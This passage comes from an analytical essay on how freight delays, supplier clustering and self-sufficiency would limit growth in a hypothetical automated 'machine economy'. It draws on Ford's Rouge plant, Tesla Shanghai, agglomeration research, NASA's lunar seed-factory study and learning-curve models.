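Most of Ford's customers lived farther away, so the company sent parts to 31 assembly plants around the country. The average shipment took 6.16 days. At 8,000 cars a day, parts for about 49,000 cars were always in transit to these plants, as Little's law predicts. Including this shipment, the journey from the mine to an assembly plant took about nine and a half days, more than eight of them in transit.

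Ford's inventory suggests an even longer average. The company held about $50 million worth of raw materials and finished goods, or about 18 days of output if a car sold for roughly $350. Ice closed the Great Lakes every winter, so the blast furnaces alone needed months of ore in storage. But Ford estimated that the methods of 1921 would have required nearly $200 million of inventory, and wrote that the savings had in effect paid for the company's expansion. These savings are a company-wide example of the one-time gain from a shorter delay.

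The Rouge still depended on distant places. Ford owned forests and iron mines around the Great Lakes, coal land in Kentucky, West Virginia and Pennsylvania, and a rubber plantation in Brazil. Even so, the plant never had fewer than 6,000 suppliers, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Rouge Factory Tour* (2025). Although the Rouge could turn ore into cars, it made only a small part of its own machinery, so it could not build another plant like itself from ore.

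Ford did not think most production belonged on one site. In Ford's experience, small plants that each made one part were usually cheaper, and the large Rouge plant paid only because it handled heavy raw materials. It was better to do final assembly near the buyer, since a freight car held 130 unassembled car bodies but only seven assembled ones. A machine economy would have less need to ship its products out, because many of its new machines could be used close to where they were made.

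### Parts the same day in Shenzhen

Shenzhen, in southern China, shows how fast a cluster of separately owned firms can work. Thousands of electronics firms operate there and in nearby cities such as Dongguan, most of them within two or three hours of each other by truck. Engineers who work there describe getting standard components the same day and a simple custom circuit board within a day or two. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and the time for the circuit board includes manufacture as well as freight.

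Short delivery times help most when a design is still changing. If a new robot needs ten rounds of prototypes and each round waits two days for parts instead of ten, the design is ready 80 days sooner. Steady production gains less, because a factory with predictable needs can order parts ahead.

Shenzhen imports many of its most valuable inputs, including advanced chips and many of the machines that place components on circuit boards. China spends more than $350 billion a year on imported chips. Importing chips hardly slows the cluster, because they travel by air.

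### How Tesla's Shanghai factory found local suppliers

When Tesla's Shanghai factory began assembling cars in October 2019, about 30 percent of each car came from China, according to the encyclopedia article *Gigafactory Shanghai*. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce's *Shanghai gigafactory boosts Tesla's global delivery speed* (2022) puts the share at 86 percent by around the end of 2021, while a Tesla vice president quoted on the fan site Tesmanian put it at 90 percent. The two sources may have counted differently. Localizing most of the supply chain took about two years, more than four times the 168 days it took to build the factory.

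The share later passed 95 percent but seems to have risen little since. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla Shanghai factory hits 4m car output mark* (2025) put it at 95 percent, and Tesla still described it as above 95 percent in April 2026, according to Ren's *Shanghai Gigafactory key to Tesla's global drive* (2026). By then the company had more than 400 Chinese suppliers, over 60 of which also supplied its factories elsewhere.

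These figures probably overstate closure. None of the reports specifies whether the share is measured by value or by number of parts, and a part from a Chinese supplier may contain imported chips or materials. "Local" also means anywhere in China, although many suppliers are in the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai.

A later factory localized its supply chain much faster. Tesla's Shanghai battery plant opened in February 2025 and passed 95 percent domestic sourcing within months, according to Zhuang in *Tesla's Shanghai battery megafactory achieves over 95% localization of components*. China already had the world's largest battery industry, so Tesla had far fewer suppliers to develop. The first factory of its kind in a region spends the most time developing suppliers, and later factories can use the same ones.

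### Why factories cluster today

The economist Alfred Marshall argued that firms settle near each other because they save on moving goods, draw on the same pool of workers, and pick up each other's know-how. All three would make firms in the same industry gather, so a study of one industry cannot easily separate them. *What Causes Industry Agglomeration?* (Ellison, Glaeser and Kerr, 2007) looked at pairs of industries instead. An industry should settle near its suppliers and customers if freight matters, and near industries that hire the same occupations if workers matter.

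They measured how closely two industries gather with an index:

γ = Σₘ (sₘ₁ − xₘ)(sₘ₂ − xₘ) / (1 − Σₘ xₘ²)

Here sₘ₁ and sₘ₂ are the shares of each industry's jobs that are in area m, and xₘ is that area's share of all jobs. Suppose a country has two areas of equal size. The index is 1 if both industries are entirely in the same area, −1 if they are entirely in different areas, and 0 if either is spread evenly across the two.

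Ellison and colleagues calculated the index for 7,381 pairs of American manufacturing industries in 1987. They compared it with how much each pair traded, how similar their workforces were, and how much technology flowed between them. When trade was one standard deviation higher, the index tended to be 0.149 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.146 for workforce similarity and 0.112 for technology flows. Trade in goods therefore accounts for a little over a third of the three effects combined, though they consider all three roughly equal.

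Industries may also trade because they are neighbors, rather than locate near each other because they trade. The study checked this with British data on trade, jobs and patents, which American geography could not have shaped. When technology was left out, trade and similar workforces both still mattered. When it was included, only the workforce effect remained statistically significant at the state level, partly because the British data could not separate technology from trade.

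Freight also seems to matter less than it once did. Diodato, Neffke and O'Clery (*Why do Industries Coagglomerate?*, 2018) found that American industries tended to locate near their trading partners in the early twentieth century, but that the need for workers with similar skills became more important in recent decades. In manufacturing, however, they found that links between suppliers and customers still explain much of which industries locate together.

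Some of the effect of trade on where industries locate may be an effect of know-how. In *Co-location of skill-related suppliers*, Juhász, Elekes and colleagues (2026) used Hungarian tax and employment records to trace which firms traded and which exchanged workers. They found that trade draws industries together mainly when they also use similar skills. Their explanation is that some customers have to understand how a part is made to use it well, which is easier to learn in person.

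Full automation would weaken two of Marshall's reasons for industries to cluster. A factory could load new skills onto its robots instead of hiring workers who have them. It could also keep spare robots, since making robots takes only 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Know-how could be sent as software, although rival owners might keep secrets and some faulty parts would still have to be shipped to the people or machines that could diagnose them.

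The remaining reason would become stronger. Counting only the cost of tied-up capital, a day's delay would be about 14 times as expensive in an economy growing at 0.7 per year as at 5 percent interest. Even then, putting two factories one day apart instead of three would save only about 0.4 percent of the value of the goods they exchange. A machine economy would therefore have good reason to avoid ocean shipping, but little reason to concentrate its factories in one city.

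### What a lunar factory could not make

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a lunar factory that could build copies of itself, designed by a NASA study group in the summer of 1980. The 100-ton "seed" would make its own weight in machinery every year from lunar soil. The Moon is an extreme test of closure, the ability of a factory to make its own parts, because every imported part has to travel by rocket.

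The group first asked whether the soil contained the right elements. For each element n, they calculated an extraction ratio, the kilograms of soil needed to make one kilogram of machinery:

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction the factory recovers, assumed to be 93 percent. Iron makes up 13.2 percent of the soil, so machinery that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so machinery that is 1 percent copper needs about 750 kilograms. The factory can extract every element from the same soil, so the element that requires the most soil determines how much it has to dig.

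| Mix of materials | Number of elements | Soil per kg of machinery, for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Factory designed for the Moon | 18 | 45 kg |
| American use of non-fuel minerals, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
| American industry, 1972–1976 | 84 | 2,984 kg |

All three mixes reached 90 percent closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. The last few percent required 10 to 1,000 times as much digging. The study's *Feasibility* section therefore concludes that importing the last 5 to 10 percent, which the group called "vitamins", may be cheaper.

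High closure by weight is easier to reach than high closure by type of part, because most of a machine's weight is in a few simple pieces. A machine tool's cast-iron bed can weigh several tons and count as one type of part, while its control board may weigh half a kilogram and contain a hundred types. A region that could cast the bed but not make the board might reach 95 percent closure by weight and still be unable to build a working machine.

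The NASA group argued that four processes could make most of its factory's parts: plaster casting, vapor deposition, extrusion and laser machining. It never showed that the factory could make every type of part. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the study, estimates that the seed would have about a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds, and that checking them all would take tens of thousands of hours.

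This argument is weakest for bearings. Plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 millimeters over small distances, but the balls in a precision bearing must be round to within a fraction of a thousandth of a millimeter. The laser would have to do nearly all the shaping, and the factory would need instruments precise enough to check the result. The group named ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics as likely imports.

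Chips are even harder to produce locally. The study allowed seven tons of equipment for chipmaking, but one of today's largest lithography machines weighs well over 100 tons, and a chip plant needs hundreds of other machines. It also needs extremely pure gases and light-sensitive chemicals, each from its own specialized plant. A region could manage with older chips for simple motor controllers, but not for the computers that run advanced AI.

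Each new machine that fills a gap may need parts that the region cannot make either. If each missing part requires r further new parts on average, one gap leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. On Earth it does end, because the world's industry already makes all its own machines, but nobody knows how small a set of factories could do the same.

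A region on Earth can stop well short of making everything it needs, because imported parts can arrive by air in a week. In the supply chain that adds most of its value late, the average dollar of value is shipped about 1.6 times. If each trip took three days by road or rail, the value-weighted delay would be about five days. Imported ore and air-freighted parts might add two more, for a total of seven days instead of 71. The doubling time of 10.6 months is based on this seven-day delay.

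### Distant ores, huge plants and single suppliers

A region without good ore could mine poorer deposits nearby, but shipping in good ore would usually slow growth less. In Binder's model, doubling the capital needed to mine iron, gold, silver and various other ores lowers growth from 0.788 to 0.779 per year. Shipping good iron ore across an ocean adds at most 11 days to steel's value-weighted delay, which lowers growth by no more than 0.003 per year if steel makes up 15 percent of the value of machinery. The comparison is rough because Binder's figure covers several metals.

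Ore is also cheap to stockpile. A 60-day reserve of materials worth 5 percent of output ties up as much capital as a three-day delay on everything. Ford stockpiled ore for the winter, and a region could do the same to protect against late ships.

Stockpiles work much less well for tools that have only one supplier, such as ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. A reserve equal to the number already in use lasts for one doubling, and a reserve seven times that size lasts for only three. Stockpiles can cover an interruption, but a growing region eventually has to make the tool itself, keep importing it or design its products so that they don't require it.

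Designers can avoid some scarce materials. Aluminum can replace copper in many cables, though the cables have to be thicker. Motors with ferrite magnets or no permanent magnets need no rare earths, so they would avoid the magnet's four sea journeys, but they tend to be heavier for the same power. In an extreme example, the lunar design that used 18 elements instead of 84 reduced the soil needed for full closure by a factor of 66.

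Plant size is another limit. Chemical engineers often assume that a plant's cost rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, so a plant a tenth the size costs a quarter as much and needs about 2.5 times the capital per ton of output. A small region may therefore be better off importing chemicals or chips than making them in a miniature plant. Rapid growth would soon remove this disadvantage, because a region that needs only a sixteenth of a full-sized plant's output will need all of it after four doublings. Some smaller plants, such as steel mills that melt scrap in electric furnaces, are already competitive, but a fast-growing economy would have too little scrap to rely on them.

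Gathering production in one place also cannot keep distances short indefinitely, because the site itself would grow. Freitas and Gilbreath report a geometrical argument that factories packed tightly on flat ground soon enclose each other and can then expand only at the edges. They add that roads and conveyors between the units would let the inner ones keep contributing, but distances would still grow. The Rouge covered about 4 square kilometers in 1926. After ten doublings, the same kind of plant would cover about 4,100 square kilometers, a square 64 kilometers across, which a truck can cross in an hour. After 20 doublings, it would cover more than half of the land area of the 48 contiguous United States. Taller buildings and more productive machines would only postpone this growth.

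### Is it worth the time to move?

The time needed to build local suppliers could cancel the gain from shorter transit. Suppose a country postpones growth by six months to move its suppliers together, and then saves one month per doubling. It would need six doublings, or nearly six years, to catch up with a country that kept shipping parts by sea. If the other country used air freight or faster ships, the saving per doubling would be less than half a month, and catching up would take more than a decade.

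Even without relocating any production, a country would need several years to shift to maximum growth, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In the United States, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Tearing down working factories, or dropping foreign suppliers before local ones were ready, would slow this shift when machines were scarcest.

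But the shift also makes gathering easier, because most of the factories the economy needs do not exist yet. After three doublings, seven eighths of all capital is new, even if nothing has worn out. Planners can put new factories close together and leave the old ones where they are. Tesla did something similar in Shanghai, where its factory started by assembling imported parts, switched to local ones as suppliers became available, and kept producing throughout.

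Some industries would have to start almost from nothing. A country that makes 1 percent of the magnets or machine tools it needs must expand that industry a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings. If the industry can double every four months with help from the rest of the economy, this takes a little over two years, and longer if the economy's needs are growing too. Binder's model may understate this problem because it leaves out foreign trade and so assumes that the country can make whatever it now imports. The model's 398 sectors are also too broad to show whether a particular bearing or chemical has a domestic producer. Binder finds similar growth rates for other rich countries, but those estimates have the same limitations.

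### One disaster could stop everything

About half of Tesla's production capacity is in Shanghai. When the city locked down against Covid in the spring of 2022, Tesla's factory there closed for about three weeks. In a machine economy gathered in one region, a complete stop of that length would lower the year's growth by about 0.045. Shortening the freight delay from 71 days to seven adds about 0.06 per year to growth, so one such stop every year would cancel almost three quarters of the gain.

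Spreading a supply chain over several countries can make it riskier. If each of five countries makes one essential part, a disaster in any of them stops production. If each country has an independent 2 percent chance of a serious stoppage each year, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent a year. If a single region with the same risk made all five parts, the chance would be 2 percent. A concentrated economy also doesn't depend on foreign export licenses or distant canals for the parts it makes itself.

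Concentrating production in one region rather than two doesn't change the expected loss of capital from disasters, but it makes recovery much harder. An earthquake or a war could destroy the factories together with all the machines needed to rebuild them. If the economy has two complete regions of equal size and loses one, the other can restore the lost capacity in one doubling, or about 11 months.

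Keeping two regions costs more at first. By the 0.6 rule, two half-sized plants cost about 32 percent more than one plant with the same total capacity. The extra cost would apply only to plants that are not yet full-sized, and one more doubling of demand would remove it. The regions could also share vitamins by air while each built its own supply. Until both had done so, a disaster at the only plant that made an essential chip could still stop growth in both.

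## What if machine economies doubled in months or weeks?

At these speeds, ocean freight would become one of the main limits on growth. If every new machine spent 44 days in freight, an economy that would otherwise double in 365 days would take 394. One that would otherwise double in 30 days would take 53, and one that would otherwise double in seven would take 24. These figures follow from the delay equation, but it is much less certain that any economy could grow that fast. There is a reasonable case for doublings in four to eight months using known production methods, but the case for doublings in weeks rests on learning curves, comparisons with animals and a power system that has not been built.

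### Learning curves

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar base their case for acceleration on this in a note for Forethought. If robots and the machines that build them become half as expensive to make, the same stock can build twice as many in a year, so the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar lacked trustworthy data for robots, so they collected estimates for other industries. Chemical output had to double between one and ten times before costs halved, and output in the whole economy had to double about three times. They settled on one to five doublings for robots.

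Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve after every n doublings. Each doubling then takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before.

| Doublings needed to halve costs | Doublings before the pace reaches one a month | Years until then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 7.1 |

Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each. Fewer than 100,000 such robots existed when they wrote, so the number could double about 30 times before reaching that limit, enough to bring the doubling time down to days or hours.

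This works for robots because there are so few of them, but power plants, mines and steelworks are already huge industries. The same 5 percent of sunlight is only about 500 times the power humanity uses now, or nine doublings. If costs halve every three doublings, nine doublings would shorten the doubling time from a year to about six and a half weeks. Davidson and Hadshar allow in a caveat that factories or infrastructure with a slower learning curve could hold everything else back.

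Another objection is that experience may not be what lowers costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) studied American military production in the Second World War, when demand depended on the war rather than on prices. It found that growing experience and technological progress from outside contributed about equally to lowering costs. The two are usually hard to separate in peacetime data because output tends to grow steadily and so rises in step with time, as What's New Under the Sun explains. If experience accounts for only half of the cost reductions, costs would halve after six doublings instead of three, and growth would take more than eight years to reach one doubling a month. AI researchers might speed up the other half too, but that is a separate assumption.

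Learning curves can also flatten. In the comments under the Forethought note, Davidson guessed that this happens as a technology nears its limits, until research opens up a new approach. Davidson also conceded that the estimates assume full reinvestment. If people kept consuming 80 percent of output, doublings would take five times as long. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) predicts only a temporary acceleration, partly because production would stop being profitable without consumers to buy the results. This is a serious objection to GDP forecasts, but it applies less to a government that wants as many machines as possible.

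### Rats and fruit flies

Animals show how fast a complicated object can copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar note that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks in good conditions. Fruit flies take about a day to double theirs, according to a footnote in the Forethought note. At 29°C an egg becomes an adult in seven days, and a female then lays up to 100 eggs a day.

Fruit flies illustrate the delay equation. The delay is the seven days a fly takes to develop, and each adult, counting males, produces 50 new flies a day. If they all survive, the equation gives a doubling time of about 27 hours, much shorter than the delay because each adult produces so many offspring. Without the delay, the population would double every 20 minutes.

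To double every week despite a 44-day voyage, machines would have to make almost eight times their own value every day. American manufacturing makes about half the value of its physical capital in a year, so the machines would have to be nearly 6,000 times as productive.

Flies are also weak and can't follow instructions, and in a laboratory somebody else makes their food, whereas a machine economy would have to produce its own inputs. But evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. When a reader made this point, Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term and that the true limit could be faster or slower. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for weekly doublings further. The animals prove that copying in days or weeks is physically possible, but not that anything able to build a steelworks could copy itself that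 fast.

### Cheaper machines and cheaper power

Binder's case for faster growth is stronger because it starts from methods that somebody has already used. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central estimate of 1 to 2 per year for the growth rate, or a doubling every four to eight months.

Some of the increase comes from getting rid of offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, which robots don't need. This change brings the doubling time to about nine and a half months, including construction and shipping lags. Machines could also be less durable. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the capital stock for most of its life, so it makes sense to build a cheaper one that wears out sooner.

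Older production methods also shorten the doubling time. Since 1947, American companies have replaced workers with equipment, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. With cheap robot labor, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and less equipment could be a better choice than a 2017 mill with five workers. The doubling time falls to four and a half to five months if the model uses the cheapest method from five years and also assumes better management, fewer offices and shorter-lived equipment.

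The individual gains vary in reliability. Binder is most confident about the gain from offices. An AI model made the engineering estimates of how flimsy each kind of equipment could be, and no measurements support them. Only 97 of the 398 sectors had historical counterparts similar enough to compare. Moorhouse (2026) interviews Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on a forum, commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

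Power could slow growth if the economy gave up fossil fuels. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring doubling times closer to two years than one. A reader of the Forethought note considered this a hard limit because a solar panel's *energy payback time*, the time it takes to generate the energy used to make it, is one to four years.

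Binder has since sketched a solar power system with a payback time of about ten days. The panels are thin plastic film, similar to the sheeting farmers lay on soil, and only have to last a year. Iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminum lines carry it 1,000 kilometers. Allowing for the factories that make all this and the time to build them, the power supply could double in 16 days.

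Nobody has built such a system. Its solar cells are not yet in large-scale production, and one of the battery's catalysts has worked for hundreds of hours rather than a year. More importantly, the 16 days apply only to power. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains, which Binder thinks could limit growth more than power does. When Binder made energy free in the model of today's industries, the doubling time fell only from about seven months to five and a half.

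An engineer who read *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposed a different shortcut, making everything smaller. Many industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and the engineer estimated that a miniature economy could double in about five weeks. But ovens and electric motors do not speed up this way, and the miniature machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones.

### The same voyage at different speeds

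The table applies the delay equation to a range of speeds. As before, it assumes that every new unit of capital waits the same length of time.

| Doubling time with no delay | 1-day delay | 7 days | 14 days | 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 366 | 370 | 375 | 394 |
| 180 days | 181 | 185 | 189 | 208 |
| 30 days | 31 | 35 | 39 | 53 |
| 7 days | 7.7 | 11 | 14 | 24 |

A voyage matters more in a faster-growing economy because the economy grows more while the ship is at sea. In the first row, the economy grows by 8 percent during a 44-day voyage, so the machines arriving today were made when factories were only slightly smaller. In the 30-day row it grows by 77 percent, and in the last row it becomes three and a half times as large. Deliveries in the last row are small because a much smaller economy made them, and only 29 percent of all existing machines are at work while the rest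 are in transit.

Better factories can't fully make up for freight delays. If the factories in the last row became twice as productive, the doubling time with a 44-day delay would fall from 24 days to 18, rather than to 12. Learning curves shorten manufacturing time much more than ocean transit time.

Binder's power system behaves similarly. Materials pass through two or three transport links between the mine and the solar field. With a 12-day delay at each link, the shortest doubling time is still at most about a month.

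### What would still be worth shipping?

Producers in a fast-growing economy would try to avoid shipping by sea anything that factories need to make more machines. Goods that factories don't need for this, such as furniture or medicine, could still go by sea without slowing growth much. For everything else, the loss from waiting depends on how much the economy grows during the voyage. The table shows, for each dollar put into a shipment, how many dollars' worth of goods the economy could have had instead by the day the shipment arrived.

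| Journey | Doubling every year | Every 30 days | Every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days by road or rail | $1.01 | $1.07 | $1.35 |
| 7 days by air | $1.01 | $1.18 | $2.00 |
| 18 days, Australian ore to China | $1.03 | $1.52 | $5.94 |
| 44 days by container | $1.09 | $2.76 | $78 |

If the machine economy doubled every month, a machine that spent 44 days in freight would cost almost three times as much as one made nearby. Shipping iron ore would still be tolerable. Ore makes up about a quarter of the value of steel, so an 18-day voyage would raise the cost of steel by 13 percent. If the economy doubled every week, the same voyage would more than double the cost of steel, and even poor local ore would probably be a better choice.

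Stockpiles would also be less useful. A reserve that would last 60 days at today's rate of use would run out in 38 days if use doubled every month, and in 20 if it doubled every week.

### Sending a seed instead of a stream

Suppose a region 44 days away by sea wants a million tons of machinery a year from now. Factories there and at home can double every 30 days if they reinvest everything.

The home country could send a seed factory, as NASA's study group proposed for the Moon, and let it build the rest. If the seed leaves today, it has 321 days to grow after it arrives. In that time it can double 10.7 times, growing by a factor of about 1,660, so it needs to weigh only about 600 tons at the start. The home country could instead make all the machinery itself and send it in a stream of around 83,000 forty-foot containers, each holding 12 tons.

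Both plans reduce the home country's growth by about the same amount, provided the containers leave as late as possible, because the 600 tons would have grown to a million tons at home by day 321, when the containers would have to sail. The seed's advantage is that it requires less freight. Under either plan, the ocean crossing delays each machine, or the machines it descends from, only once.

Repeated crossings slow growth much more. If every new machine in the overseas region had to spend 44 days in freight before starting work, the region would double every 53 days, and the 600 tons would grow to only about 39,000.

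A seed is also small enough to send by air. If it arrived after a week, it would have time for 11.9 doublings, so about 260 tons would be enough to grow to a million tons. A large cargo plane carrying 80 tons could deliver the seed in four flights, while flying in a million tons of finished machinery would take 12,500.

The seed is conjecture because nobody knows how much the smallest self-sufficient set of factories would weigh. If it weighed more than a million tons, the region would have to import finished machines or parts regardless of the delay. A seed that couldn't make all its own parts and imported 5 percent of its weight as it grew would need about 50,000 tons of parts during the year. Delivering them would take more than 600 flights, about half of them in the last month.

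### Distance inside one region

Hauls within a region also get longer as the region spreads out. If each machine needs a fixed amount of land, every doubling of the economy makes the typical haul about 41 percent longer. The delay would still be small after ten doublings because trucks could cover the distance quickly, as in the example of the enlarged Rouge plant.

The amount of trucking is a bigger problem. With each doubling, the region moves twice as many tons 41 percent farther, so it needs 2.8 times as much transport. If roads, railways and vehicles start as 1 percent of all capital, they make up about a quarter of it after ten doublings. They also have to be ready on time, because in an economy that doubles every week, a road that opens a week late gets twice the traffic its planners expected.

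Planners could avoid most of this by building many districts that each make nearly everything they need, so that hauls stay short however large the region becomes. This depends on how small a nearly self-sufficient district can be, which is unknown and also determines whether a seed would work. The Foundation for American Innovation essay makes a related argument that congestion eventually outweighs the benefit of moving everyone to a single giant city.

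Sending power over long distances would also slow growth. In Binder's design, the power supply could double in about ten days if factories stood next to the panels, compared with 16 days if the power had to travel 1,000 kilometers. Longer lines need more metal, and making metal takes energy.

Mines cannot move closer to the factories, so as the nearest deposits run out, ore has to come from farther away or from poorer rock. Opening a new mine is also slow. A reader of the Forethought note cited averages of more than ten years for exploration and feasibility studies, 1.8 years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. Davidson asked in reply how much of that was bureaucracy and how much faster robots could work around the clock with ten times the budget. Nobody has tested this, but even if construction were ten times faster, it would still take about three months, long enough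 for 13 doublings in an economy that doubled every week.

Another reader pointed out that expansion across space is slower than exponential growth. If each machine kept using the same amount of land, the edge of the region would eventually have to advance very quickly. For a circular region with a radius of 1,000 kilometers, about the size of India, the edge would have to move outward by 12 kilometers a day for monthly doublings and 50 for weekly doublings. At the weekly pace, the region would need all the land on Earth less than six weeks later.
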